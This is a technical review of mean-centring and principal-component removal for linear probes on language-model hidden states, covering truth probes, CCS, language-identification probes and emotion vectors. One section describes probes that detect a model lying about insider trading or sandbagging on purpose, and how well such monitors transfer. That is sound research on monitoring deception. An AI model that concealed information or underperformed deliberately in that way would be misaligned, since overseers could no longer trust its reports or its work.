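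Testing a probe on questions with new content does not show whether it will work on new wording. Zolfaghari's probes kept an AUROC above 0.99 for four of the five models on questions from another dataset, but AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 for all five on paraphrases of questions from the original dataset. Zolfaghari warns that the models in the paraphrase test may have had different fine-tuning settings, which could account for some of the drop.

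With several tokens per text, a significance test should count the texts, not the tokens, as independent examples.

Holding out a whole task makes within-task centring harder, because the training folds contain no examples from which to compute that task's mean. The researcher can estimate the mean from a separate batch of unlabelled examples of the held-out task, but the resulting score applies only where such a batch is available. The class proportions in the batch also affect where the threshold should be.

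Groups can overlap, for instance when the same question appears in several templates and some of the resulting vectors are duplicates. The safest rule is to put any two examples in the same group if they share a question or a template, or if their vectors are duplicates. If this puts the whole dataset in one group, the researcher can instead choose a test fold and drop every training example linked to a test example in any of these ways.

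## Experiments with mean-centring on model activations

Hidden states from unrelated texts often point in almost the same direction because each is the sum of a large shared offset and a smaller part that varies from text to text. In a transformer, a hidden state starts as a fixed vector for the token at its position, and every layer adds to it. If all prompts use a template that ends with a full stop, their last hidden states start out identical, and the layers then add similar vectors to each because the template's wording is the same. Subtracting the mean hidden state removes this offset.

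### The size of the offset

Write a hidden state as h = m + e, where m is the mean over all examples and e is the deviation of one example, with a typical length of r. If the deviations of different examples are unrelated, then

average cosine ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + r²)

Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, measured an average cosine of 0.9999 between raw states of Mamba-130M. Mamba is not a transformer. It reads text by updating a state of fixed size at every token. By the formula, a cosine of 0.9999 means that the part that varies between sentences is only about 1% as long as the offset. Wagh and Singh also give figures for averaged token outputs and for RoBERTa, a transformer of similar size:

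| Vectors | Average cosine | r as a share of ‖m‖ |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, raw final state, unrelated sentences | 0.9999 | 1% |
| Mamba, raw final state, benchmark pairs | 0.9992 | 3% |
| RoBERTa, first token, benchmark pairs | 0.9985 | 4% |
| Mamba, mean over tokens, benchmark pairs | 0.9966 | 6% |
| RoBERTa, mean over tokens, benchmark pairs | 0.9839 | 13% |
| Mamba, mean over tokens, ten unrelated sentences | 0.453 | 110% |

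The choice of sentences alone probably doesn't explain the large gap between the two figures for Mamba's token averages, so the exact values may be unreliable.

An offset this large makes the cosine between raw hidden states useless for analysis, because almost every pair looks similar. It also distorts probes without an intercept and principal components computed without centring. It has no effect on distances between hidden states, on the class difference, or on a fully trained probe with an unpenalised intercept, for the reasons given in the section on algebra.

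Wagh and Singh attribute a probe's failure to the offset, which they argue made its input effectively constant. The probe, a small neural network trained on Mamba's raw final state to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, classified all 1,043 validation sentences as grammatical, including the 322 that were not. But the same kind of state gave 79.0% accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews, and RoBERTa's first-token vectors gave 82.8% despite an average cosine of 0.9985, so the small part that varies can still carry the information. The failure may lie partly in the training, since the probe rescaled each vector separately, which leaves the shared offset in place. Standardising each number across sentences would have made the differences between sentences about as large as the probe's other inputs usually are.

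Centring is standard practice when studying cosine similarity itself. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) compared eight language models' associations among 5,000 nouns with the similarity of the nouns' hidden states. Before computing cosines, they subtracted the mean over all the nouns, separately for each model, layer and type of prompt. Every noun appeared in every type of prompt, so the subtraction could not remove differences between nouns. Their main prediction test is a regression on similarities. Any gain from centring in such a test comes from correcting the cosines, so it would not carry over to a two-class probe with an intercept.

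### Separate means for "Yes" and "No"

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels, depends much more heavily on centring. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), who developed it, note in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that the hidden states of a question's "Yes" and "No" versions differ in two obvious ways: the versions end in different words, and one is true while the other is false. A probe trained without labels could pick up either difference. To remove the first, they subtracted the mean hidden state of all the "Yes" versions from the hidden state of each "Yes" version, and did the same for the "No" versions.

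Let A be the difference that the answer word makes and Δ the class difference between true and false. Set y to +1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The question itself cancels when the "No" version is subtracted from the "Yes" version, which leaves

before centring: A + yΔ

after centring: (y − (2p − 1))Δ

where p is the share of questions whose correct answer is yes. The answer word has gone completely. With p = ½, the pairs differ by +Δ or −Δ, as intended. With p = 0.9, they differ by 0.2Δ when the answer is yes and by −1.8Δ when it is no, and with p = 1 nothing is left.

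This is within-task centring with the answer word as the task, and unbalanced answers cause the same problem as unbalanced tasks did earlier. Burns and colleagues avoided the problem by balancing the labels in every dataset. A researcher with unlabelled questions could not do this, because it requires knowing the correct answers.

Separate centring also leaves other differences in the data. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, added the word "Banana" to half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, CCS predicted the sentiment of the reviews well without these words, but its accuracy fell to 50% when they were added, and many of the trained probes distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When the prompts included the opinion of a fictional reviewer called Alice,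 the probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment.

In an online debate, one of the researchers behind the experiment suggested that this result occurs because the model also represents the combination of the added word and the answer. The effect of the word alone should cancel, because both versions of a pair contain it. Suppose that a hidden state also contains a term abX, where a is +1 for a "positive" answer and −1 for a "negative" one, and b is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Among the "positive" versions, this term is +X for half of the prompts and −X for the other half, so it averages to zero and subtracting the mean does not remove it. The term then differs by 2bX between the two versions of a pair, which identifies the added word.

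The researcher said that unpublished plots supported this account, but that applying it to other settings was speculation. Another participant had plotted many true/false datasets and had not noticed such a pattern. The researcher also guessed that, without the separate centring, CCS would nearly always have learned the answer word. If so, centring removed the largest difference between the versions and exposed the next largest, which might not be truth.

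### Global against within-cluster means

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, work through the same mechanism and propose a finer centring:

1. Average the hidden states of the two versions of each question.
2. Sort these averages into clusters with a standard algorithm. Questions with the same added word should end up together.
3. Within each cluster, standardise the "positive" versions and the "negative" versions separately.
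4. Train CCS on the result.

If every prompt in a cluster contains "Banana", the term abX is the same for all its "positive" versions, so subtracting their mean removes it. On film reviews with added random words, Mistral-7B gave these accuracies for sentiment:

| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CCS, means over the whole dataset | 0.53 |
| CCS, means within clusters | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 |

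This is the closest of these experiments to a direct comparison of global and within-task centring on the same probe. Laurito and colleagues used the same training examples in both cases and standardised both test sets over the whole dataset, so only the preparation of the training data differs. But that preparation also rescales each cluster, so centring may not account for the whole gain. The comparison is also weak evidence about supervised probes, because logistic regression can use the labels to ignore the added word and so has less to gain. A direct test would train one supervised probe twice on the same pooled tasks, once with each kind of centring, and score both versions on the same held-out examples.

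Laurito and colleagues argue that their clusters cannot capture the truth signal, because the true and false versions of a question cancel in the average. The difference between the two versions does cancel, but the average still reflects the review's content. If the clustering algorithm separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, every "positive" version in a favourable cluster would be true, and centring would remove the signal. The 0.77 suggests that this did not happen on a large scale here.

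Laurito and colleagues also report that the method does not remove a combination of the added word with truth, and that it cannot separate what the model represents as true from what a character in the text believes. They failed to reproduce one of the earlier experiments, in which Alice's opinion was only implied, and instead found high accuracy on three models with both kinds of centring.

### Truth probes across topics

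Studies of true and false statements usually pool several topics, each with its own mean activation. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) always centre their data and use probes without an intercept, because they are interested in the direction, not the threshold. The boundary then passes through the mean they subtracted. If this is the test set's own mean and half of the test statements are true, the boundary falls midway between the two class means without using any test labels.

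The method therefore depends on class balance within each topic. The way the datasets were built mostly ensures it:

| Dataset | Share of true statements |
|---|---|
| Cities and countries | Half, with one true and one false statement per city |
| "x is larger than y" | Half, since every pair of numbers appears in both orders |
| Spanish translations | About half, after the removal of ambiguous words |
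| Two statements joined by "and" | Half on average, by random sampling |
| Scientific facts | Not exactly half, as there are 561 statements |

Small imbalances between true and false statements have little effect. If 55% of the statements in one topic are true and 45% in another, within-task centring shortens the pooled class difference by 1%.

Probes can transfer very well between centred datasets. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons in LLaMA-2 13B and 70B, and these were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations. But centring only moves the datasets to a common origin and cannot align the directions that separate their classes. In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions, so a probe trained on only one set would tend to reverse the labels on the other.

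Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, give a simple model of this problem. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let π be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate each hidden state by

h ≈ m + τg + τπq

where m is the mean of the statement's own dataset, g is a truth direction common to both kinds of statement, and q is a direction that reverses under negation. The class difference is 2(g + q) for affirmative statements and 2(g − q) for negated ones. The dot product of the two is 4(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²), which is zero if g and q have the same length. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements would then be useless on negated ones, whatever means the researcher subtracts. Training on both kinds solves the problem because q cancels. In LLaMA-3-8B, the direction g gave an AUROC of 0.98 over affirmative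 and negated statements together.

Subtracting each dataset's mean may have contributed little to this result. If exactly half of the statements in every dataset are true, the offsets cancel in the difference between all true and all false statements, and g points the same way as the ordinary difference of means. Bürger and colleagues tested their full method, which combines g with a threshold that depends on whether a statement is negated, against other probes:

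| Probe | Accuracy on held-out topics | Accuracy on lies in role-play |
|---|---|---|
| g with adjustable threshold | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Difference of means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |

The first probe's small lead over the second therefore probably comes from the threshold. The per-dataset means would matter more in unbalanced data, where the offsets would not cancel.

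An offset left in the test data can cause errors on held-out topics. The full method uses centred hidden states to find g, but applies the probe to uncentred ones. On the statements about cities, g separated true from false perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, but the probe still classified about 200 false statements as true. These were its only errors on this topic, and they occurred because the threshold had been learned from other topics. Subtracting the mean of the city statements would have put zero midway between the classes and would probably have corrected most of these errors. The same happened with the role-play lies, where the AUROC was about 1.00 and nearly all of the errors were lies classified as truthful.

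### Transfer across 25 reasoning tasks

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* tests transfer on a larger scale and without centring each test task on its own mean. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from the model's written reasoning recovers the right answer when copied into another run. The researchers standardised the states of each training task with the means and standard deviations of that task's training set, then applied the same means, standard deviations and probe weights to the other 24 tasks. In each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC was above 0.5 for 587 of the 600 pairs of training and test tasks.

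The choice of mean for the test task cannot have affected this count, because it does not change the AUROC. The standard deviations do matter, because they change how much weight each number in the hidden state receives.

An AUROC just above 0.5 is also a low bar, and the 600 pairs are not independent, since each task appears in 48 of them. The averages are more informative:

| Test task | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
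|---|---|---|
| Same task, new questions | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Different task, same type of reasoning | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Different type of reasoning | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Control probes that could use only a state's position in the reasoning averaged 0.518 and 0.507 on other tasks, so position does not explain the transfer. Some of the signal is shared between tasks, but much of it is not.

The probes' accuracy would have depended on the mean used for centring. The researchers trained the probes on equal numbers of both classes, but in LLaMA 3.1 8B only 17% of the states in an average task recover the answer. Centring a test task with that split on its own mean would put the recovering states at 0.83Δ and the others at −0.17Δ, where Δ is the difference between the class means. The midpoint between the classes would then be 0.33Δ, so a threshold at zero would wrongly classify many of the failing states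 as recovering the answer.

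## Experiments that remove or keep the top principal components

Component removal goes further than centring by deleting the few directions along which hidden states vary most. The practice comes from work on word vectors, where each word has the same vector in every sentence. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu, Bhat and Viswanath (2018) subtracted the mean of all word vectors and then projected out the top few principal components, about one for every hundred dimensions. The processed vectors gave better results on word similarity, word categorisation, analogies, sentence similarity and text classification.

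### Similarity scores and trained probes

Removing the top components can help similarity tests more than trained probes, because a cosine has no adjustable weights. Suppose that each word vector has 100 uncorrelated numbers with a mean of zero. The first has a variance of 100 and the other 99 have a variance of 1 each, so the first accounts for about half of the total variance. The dot product of two unrelated vectors is a sum of 100 products. The variance of each product is the square of that number's variance, so it is 10,000 for the first product and 1 for each of the others. The first number therefore produces 99% of the variation in the dot product. If it encodes how common a word is, two words will look similar mainly because they are equally common. Removing that component makes the similarity depend on the other 99 numbers instead.

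A trained probe can get the same benefit as removing the first number by giving that number a weight of zero. If removing it still helps the probe, the reason must be how the probe is trained, as the algebra showed.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, applied a similarity score and linear probes to the same 768-dimensional hidden states from the last layer of BERT. They trained the probes to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. They describe their operation as deleting principal components, but this report calls it truncation because they deleted the smallest first.

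| Share of components deleted, smallest first | Components kept | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 80% |
| About 55% | About 345 | 75% |
| About 85% | About 115 | 70% |
| 97% | About 23 | 63% |

Chance is 50%, so the top 23 components preserve 13 of the original 30 points above chance. The components in the lower half of the ranking account for hardly any of the variance, but deleting them alone lowered accuracy by 5 points.

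Ding and colleagues compared the truncated states with the originals using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of how alike two sets of hidden states are. They checked when the difference exceeded the usual difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights. Measured by CKA, the difference became that large only after 97% of the components had been deleted, and by then the probe had lost 17 points.

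The formula for CKA explains its insensitivity. If λₖ is the variance along component k, the CKA between the full states and the truncated ones is

√( sum of λₖ² over the kept components / sum of λₖ² over all components )

In the example with 100 numbers, keeping only the first discards 99 dimensions and half of the variance, yet still gives a CKA of 0.995. A probe on the truncated states would be at chance for any property encoded only in the discarded dimensions. Two sets of hidden states that are nearly identical by such a measure can therefore give very different probe results.

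### Why truncation hardly affects the difference of means

Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller loss in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*. They trained probes to distinguish rhetorical questions from genuine ones in Twitter and Reddit posts, using models such as Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Truncating the hidden states to 64 components changed the AUROC of difference-of-means probes by less than one percentage point at every layer.

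The type of probe could explain much of the contrast with BERT. A difference-of-means probe weights each component by the distance between the class means along it. For two equally common classes, this distance is at most 2√λₖ, where λₖ is the variance along component k, because the difference between the classes adds to that variance. A component with little variance therefore gets a small weight and has almost no effect on the score. Logistic regression and LDA can give such a component a large weight.

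Take two numbers that are uncorrelated within each class, and two equally common classes. Along the first number, the class means are 4 apart and the within-class standard deviation is 10. Along the second, they are 0.25 apart and the standard deviation is 0.1. The first principal component is almost exactly the first number, and truncating to it has the following effect:

| Probe | AUROC, both components | AUROC, first component only |
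|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Best linear probe (LDA) | 0.96 | 0.61 |

Truncation removed nearly all of the usable signal here, but a researcher who checked only the difference of means would conclude that it was harmless.

Yao and colleagues compared the 64 components with the full hidden states only for the difference of means, then also used the 64 components for logistic regression and support vector machines. They argue that later components are unlikely to add much signal, because the 64th explains well under 1% of the variance and later ones explain even less. But a component's variance does not determine how well it separates the classes, as the example shows. Thousands of later components can also explain a large share of the variance together, even if each explains very little.

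Using only the top 64 components may still have been sensible, because their Reddit dataset has only 384 training examples and they report that it made training more stable. At the last token, the trained probes reached an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.90 on the Twitter data, against about 0.8 for the difference of means in the deeper layers. The top 64 components clearly contain a strong signal, but logistic regression might have found more outside them.

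### Class signal in the first component

Sometimes a single component is enough for classification. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) took contrast pairs from layer 16, in the middle of Llama-2-7B, and centred them in the same way as for CCS. They subtracted one member of each pair from the other, ran PCA on the differences, and used each component on its own as a classifier, which is equivalent to truncating to a single component.

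They did this at two neighbouring tokens: the answer word and the full stop after it.

| Dataset | Answer token, PC1 | Full stop, PC1 | Full stop, best of PC2 to PC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.94 (PC4) |
| Spanish translations | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.61 (PC5) |
| Cities and countries | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 (PC2) |
| Amazon reviews | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.92 (PC2) |
| Film reviews | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.53 (PC5) |

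For the statements about cities, the first component classifies 99% of the pairs correctly at the answer token. One token later, the first component is at chance and the second is 97% accurate. Removing the first component of the differences would therefore delete the main signal at the answer token but not at the next token. For the Spanish translations, it would delete the main signal at both tokens.

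These components come from differences between paired hidden states, where the class is easier to find than in pooled hidden states. A hidden state can be written as q + τΔ/2 + ε, where q is the content that both members of a pair share, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and ε is the remaining variation. In pooled data with balanced classes, the class contributes a variance of ‖Δ‖²/4, and q and ε can contribute more. In the differences, q cancels, the class contributes ‖Δ‖², and the variance of ε doubles if ε is independent between the two members. The class can therefore be the first component of the differences but rank far lower in the pooled hidden states.

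Schouten and Bloem also experimented on pooled hidden states, training probes with each term of the CCS objective alone. The consistency term makes the probabilities for the two members of a pair add up to 1, and the confidence term pushes them towards 0 and 1. For a weight vector of fixed length, the confidence term favours directions along which the hidden states vary strongly. On film reviews, the directions from the confidence term had an average cosine of more than 0.5 with the first component of the pooled data, while those from the consistency term lay almost entirely outside the top components. Across the five datasets in the table, average accuracies were between 81% and 100% with the confidence term alone and between 60% and 70% with the consistency term alone. So at the answer token, a substantial part of the class difference lies in the high-variance directions even without the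 subtraction.

The first component can also carry a different property. In the COPA dataset, the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event. At the answer token, the first component of the differences was only 54% accurate, and the second was 71%. Using a related method, Schouten and Bloem looked at the pairs that scored most extremely on the leading direction and found that this direction tracked whether an option was pleasant or unpleasant. For example, it separated guests who went hungry from guests who were gracious. Plausible and implausible options often differ in pleasantness too, so pairing did not cancel it. An unsupervised method that takes the first component would learn sentiment here, and removing that component would help it.

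Schouten and Bloem's related method ranks directions by the variance of the differences minus the variance of the hidden states themselves, so a direction no longer ranks first just because it varies a lot across all texts. With hidden states taken at the full stop, the leading direction reached 93% accuracy on number comparisons, 99% on cities and 93% on Amazon reviews, where the first principal component had been close to chance. Ranking by variance alone had missed information that was already present.

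The breadth of the question also affects which component carries the signal. In *LiteEmbed*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026) ran PCA on text vectors from CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. Along the first component, terms from different categories were far apart, such as a British Shorthair cat and an SUV. Along the fourth, the largest distances were between closely related terms, such as two breeds of cat. Removing the first component would therefore probably lower the accuracy of a probe for "animal or vehicle", but might not affect a probe for "Maine Coon or Bengal". This is a prediction from the geometry, since Agarwal and colleagues measured distances between terms and did not train such probes.

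The prompt can also change the ranking. *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) varies the number of in-context examples, which are solved cases placed before the question. It measures the first component's share of the variance in the last token's hidden state, using Llama 3.2-1B on film reviews. In the later layers, this share first fell on this dataset, then rose to about 60% once the prompt had enough examples.

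Cho and colleagues also separately trained a small set of directions to make the model give the right kind of answer. The share of the variance in these directions rose with the model's accuracy and levelled off at the same point. This suggests that the dominant component in prompts with many examples is closely related to the answer. If so, removing one component would harm a sentiment probe more in those prompts than in prompts without examples. The variance figures alone cannot confirm this, because a component could have high variance for another reason.

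### Class signal outside the top components

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) report the opposite case in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. They trained logistic regression probes on the hidden states of multilingual models to recognise which of ten languages a text was in. The texts were translations of the same 1,012 sentences, so the probes could not use topic to identify the language. At each layer, they took the fewest top principal components, but at least two, that held at least 98% of the variance. They then trained one probe on the full hidden state, one on those components alone (truncation), and one on everything else (removal).

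With ten languages, chance is 10%. The probe on the full hidden state was at least 96% accurate at every layer of every model. Results for the other two probes varied widely between model families. The component counts below are for the layer where the languages overlap most by the researchers' measures, and the accuracies are for the middle layers.

| Model | Components holding 98% of variance | Top components only | Top components removed |
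|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2 of 4,096 | Near chance | 96–99% |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 2 of 4,096 | Near chance | 96–99% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2 of 2,048 | Near chance | 96–99% |
| XGLM-4.5B | 1,702 of 2,048 | Close to full hidden state | Low |
| OPT-6.7B | 3,477 of 4,096 | Close to full hidden state | Low |

In the first three models, nearly all the variance lies in two directions that contain no linear information about the language. Removing them barely reduces probe accuracy, but it doesn't improve it much either, because a well-trained probe on the full hidden state already scores at least 96%.

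XGLM, a multilingual family, and OPT, a mostly English one, show no such reversal at any layer. But the 98% rule has a very different effect on these models. It removes 2 of 4,096 dimensions in Qwen3-8B and 85% of all dimensions in OPT-6.7B, so OPT's low accuracy after removal is not evidence of what would happen if only two components were removed. The L2 penalty may also have contributed to the low accuracy, because Holmström and colleagues did not rescale the features and the penalty therefore strongly affected the low-variance directions left after removal.

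The reversal occurs only in some layers. In BLOOM-7.1B it spans layers 7 to 19 of 30, and in SmolLM3-3B layers 1 to 28 of 36. In the Qwen3 models it spans 19 to 23 consecutive layers, depending on model size. If a researcher truncated every layer at 98% of the variance and plotted accuracy by depth, language information would seem to disappear in the middle of the network and return near the end, even though the full hidden states contain it throughout.

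The results also vary with model size and later training. BLOOM-560M, the smallest of its family, needs 20 components to explain 98% of the variance, and the accuracy of the probe on its top components never falls below 77%. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the same model needs only two components at the corresponding layer. Lowering the threshold to 90% of the variance reduces the count for the untuned BLOOM-560M from 20 to two, while OPT-6.7B still needs 2,144.

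Truncation of this kind has distorted a published measure of how far models share representations between languages. The measure keeps 98% of the variance, describes each language's tokens by a Gaussian distribution, and calculates the percentage of tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own. A high percentage suggests that the languages are thoroughly mixed. The result for Qwen3-8B is 90%, but Holmström and colleagues conclude that the languages overlap in the two dimensions that remain because truncation has discarded the directions that distinguish them.

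The study uses a ten-class question, so the numbers would differ for a two-class probe. Its main lesson still applies, because a variance threshold does not depend on the labels.

### Selecting components for transfer

The probes so far were all fitted and scored on the same kind of data. The proof that removing components cannot raise the best score applies only within a single distribution, so removal could still help a probe transfer to another dataset. A probe that is ideal for its training data may depend on directions that lower its accuracy on other data.

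This is the setting of Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes to detect deceptive responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training data came from role-playing scenarios in which the model had an opportunity to lie. After dropping ambiguous cases, they had 172 deceptive responses and 59 honest ones. They tested the probes on three other datasets:

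- in Insider Trading Report, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information;
- in Insider Trading Confirm, the model has already concealed this and faces a direct question about it;
- in Sandbagging, the model has instructions to underperform deliberately on some tasks.

They averaged the hidden states at layer 15 over the response, standardised them with the means and standard deviations of the role-playing data, and computed the principal components from the same data. The hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, but 231 examples can yield at most 230 components, and most of the experiments use only the top 100 of these.

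A logistic regression trained on the full hidden states from role-playing data had an AUROC of 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm, but only 0.706 on Insider Trading Report and 0.606 on Sandbagging. When Yoo and Skapars trained on the target datasets instead, using the top 100 principal components, the AUROCs were 0.950, 0.936 and 0.869. The 100 components therefore contained the information needed, but the probe trained on role-playing had weighted them badly for the new data.

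To see how well a probe trained on role-playing could do with the right components, they ran a greedy search:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Add each of the remaining components in turn, train a probe on the role-playing data, and score it on the target data.
3. Keep the component that raises the target AUROC most.
4. Repeat until no component adds more than 0.001.

The search used four fifths of the target data, and the final score used the remaining fifth, with the folds rotated. The search chose 15 components on average for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging.

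| Training data and components | Insider Trading Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, full hidden state | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-playing, greedy selection | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target dataset, top 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Yoo and Skapars stress that the greedy scores are an upper bound on transfer, because the search uses labels from the target. The held-out folds prevent chance fits to individual test examples from inflating the scores, but a monitor for unfamiliar kinds of deception would have no target labels to search with.

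A control experiment kept the same number of components but chose those with the highest variance. This matched the greedy selection only on Insider Trading Confirm, where transfer was already good, and performed far worse on the other two datasets. Reducing the number of dimensions is therefore not enough to explain the gain.

### Why a useful component can harm transfer

To explain the greedy choices, Yoo and Skapars tested whether the search picks the components that a target-trained probe weights most heavily, or those that the role-playing probe weights most heavily. They ranked the components by each probe's weights, multiplied by the component's standard deviation, and trained new probes on the role-playing data using the top-ranked components.

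Neither ranking reproduced the greedy result. The components that mattered most to the role-playing probe transferred about as well as the full hidden state. Those that mattered most to the target probe did well on Insider Trading Report, but the resulting probe scored below chance on Sandbagging.

The second failure looks odd, since these components separate the target classes well. The sign of the weights can explain it. Let aₖ be the weight that training on the source dataset gives to component k, and δₖ the distance between the class means along that component in the target. The distance between the mean scores of the two target classes is then

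sum of aₖδₖ over the kept components

A component helps only if aₖ and δₖ have the same sign. Even a component that separates both datasets perfectly will shift the scores in the wrong direction if deceptive responses lie on its positive side in role-playing and on its negative side in Sandbagging.

Consider two uncorrelated components, each with a within-class variance of 1 in the target. Training on the source gives them weights of 3 and 1, and the target class means differ by −1 and 2:

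| Probe | AUROC on target, both components | AUROC on target, first removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on source | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Trained on target | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Removing the same component fixes one probe and slightly harms the other, so whether a component contains class information doesn't determine whether keeping it helps transfer.

The lists of selected components fit this picture. The following table gives the ones among the first ten.

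| Selection method | Selected components among PC1 to PC10 |
|---|---|
| 15 largest weights, role-playing probe | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 15 largest weights, Insider Trading Report probe | 1, 4, 5, 6 |
| 15 largest weights, Insider Trading Confirm probe | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8 |
| 15 largest weights, Sandbagging probe | 4, 10 |
| Greedy, Insider Trading Report | 6, 9 |
| Greedy, Insider Trading Confirm | None |
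| Greedy, Sandbagging | 9 |

The greedy search never chose any of the first five components, although the role-playing probe weighted all five heavily. Removing these five would keep every component the search chose, so it might improve transfer without any target labels. Yoo and Skapars did not report this test. It might not help, because many of the remaining components may also hurt transfer, and because a greedy search can skip a useful component when another already supplies the same information.

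Greedy selection chose many low-variance components, such as PC89, PC93 and PC97. With only 231 examples, sampling noise strongly affects these components, and another set of role-playing responses would probably give different ones. Choosing the same component numbers is therefore unlikely to work on other data.

### Selection by description

Yoo and Skapars also looked for a way to select components without target data. For each of the 100 components, they showed GPT-5-mini the eight role-playing examples with the highest scores and the eight with the lowest. GPT-5-mini described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They instructed it to give low ratings to surface cues and habits of wording. They ran the rating twice and kept the 19 components that scored 6, the highest rating given, both times.

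A probe on these 19 components, trained only on role-playing data, reached 0.881 on Insider Trading Report, which closed 78% of the gap between the full hidden state and the greedy search. On Sandbagging it reached 0.662, which closed 25%. The 19 components with the highest variance did much worse on both datasets, and the 81 components left after removing the selected ones did worse on all three.

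The descriptions suggest which components may transfer. GPT-5-mini described PC62 as a contrast between denying or deflecting and giving details. PC62 scored 6, and the greedy search chose it for two targets. PC7, which had the largest weight in the role-playing probe, depended heavily on an explicit "No" and scored 3. But the ratings were far from perfect. PC9 also scored 3, because it seemed to distinguish talk of medical leave from talk of projects, yet the greedy search chose it for two targets.

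The result is stronger on Insider Trading Report than on Sandbagging. On Insider Trading Report, the gain over the full hidden state is 0.175, and the chance standard deviation is about 0.04, based on 61 deceptive and 194 honest responses. On Sandbagging, the gain is 0.056 and the chance standard deviation is 0.024. The two probes in each comparison are tested on the same examples, so a proper test would compare them example by example, but the gain on Sandbagging is small enough that the experiment should be repeated.

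Testing random sets of 19 components would be a useful further control, to show how much of the gain comes from the ratings and how much comes from dropping most of the components on which the role-playing probe relied. Yoo and Skapars chose layer 15 because it had the highest AUROC across domains in an earlier analysis. If that analysis included the same target datasets, the choice of layer indirectly used some information from them. All the results come from one model and one training dataset.

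### Components from separate datasets

Principal components depend on the dataset they are computed from. Yao and colleagues computed 64 components separately for their Twitter and Reddit datasets and compared components of the same rank. The average cosine between them was close to zero at every layer. Removing the first component can therefore delete almost unrelated directions in two datasets, even when the model and the question are the same.

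Their transfer test shows one way to handle this. They trained each probe in its own dataset's principal components, converted the weights back to the full hidden state, and applied them unchanged to the other dataset. The truncation happens within each task, and the conversion lets a single weight vector score all examples. The AUROC was around 0.7 to 0.8.

Removing the top components separately within each task would carry a greater risk of removing the class difference. Differences between tasks would no longer take up the top ranks, so the class difference could rank higher, as it can after within-task centring. Each task would also lose different directions, so if the researcher then pooled the tasks, a probe weight that helped in one task might have no effect in another. Using one fixed set of components for all tasks avoids the second problem, and computing that set from neutral text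 reduces the first.

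## Removing unwanted variation while keeping the class difference

Ordinary principal component removal can also remove a strong class difference, because it computes the components from data pooled across both classes. Four alternatives choose the directions to remove in other ways.

| Method | What it needs | When it still deletes class signal |
|---|---|---|
| Components from neutral text | Texts in which the class does not vary | The class difference lies along directions that also vary strongly in neutral text |
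| Components from class-centred data | Class labels for the training examples | The class difference lies along directions that vary strongly within each class |
| Regression on a measured variable | The variable's value for every example, including test examples | The variable is correlated with the class |
| LEACE on a nuisance label | The nuisance label for the training examples | The nuisance groups differ in class proportions, or their offset points along the class difference |

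### Components from neutral text

In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that content unrelated to emotion could influence the scores along these vectors, and used neutral text to clean them. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, describes the procedure and repeats it on Gemma-2-27B:

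1. Collect short stories that each depict one emotion (205,200 in both studies).
2. Average each story's hidden states from the 50th token on.
3. For each emotion, take the mean over its stories and subtract the mean over all emotions.
4. Run emotionally neutral transcripts through the same model and compute the principal components of their hidden states.
5. Take just enough top components to explain 50% of the neutral variance, and project them out of every emotion vector.

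Step 5 removes the neutral components from the vectors, but removing them from the hidden states would give the same scores. For a vector w and a hidden state h, (Pw)·h = w·(Ph), where P = I − VVᵀ and the columns of V are the neutral components. Scoring raw hidden states with a cleaned vector is therefore equivalent to component removal on the hidden states, using components from another dataset.

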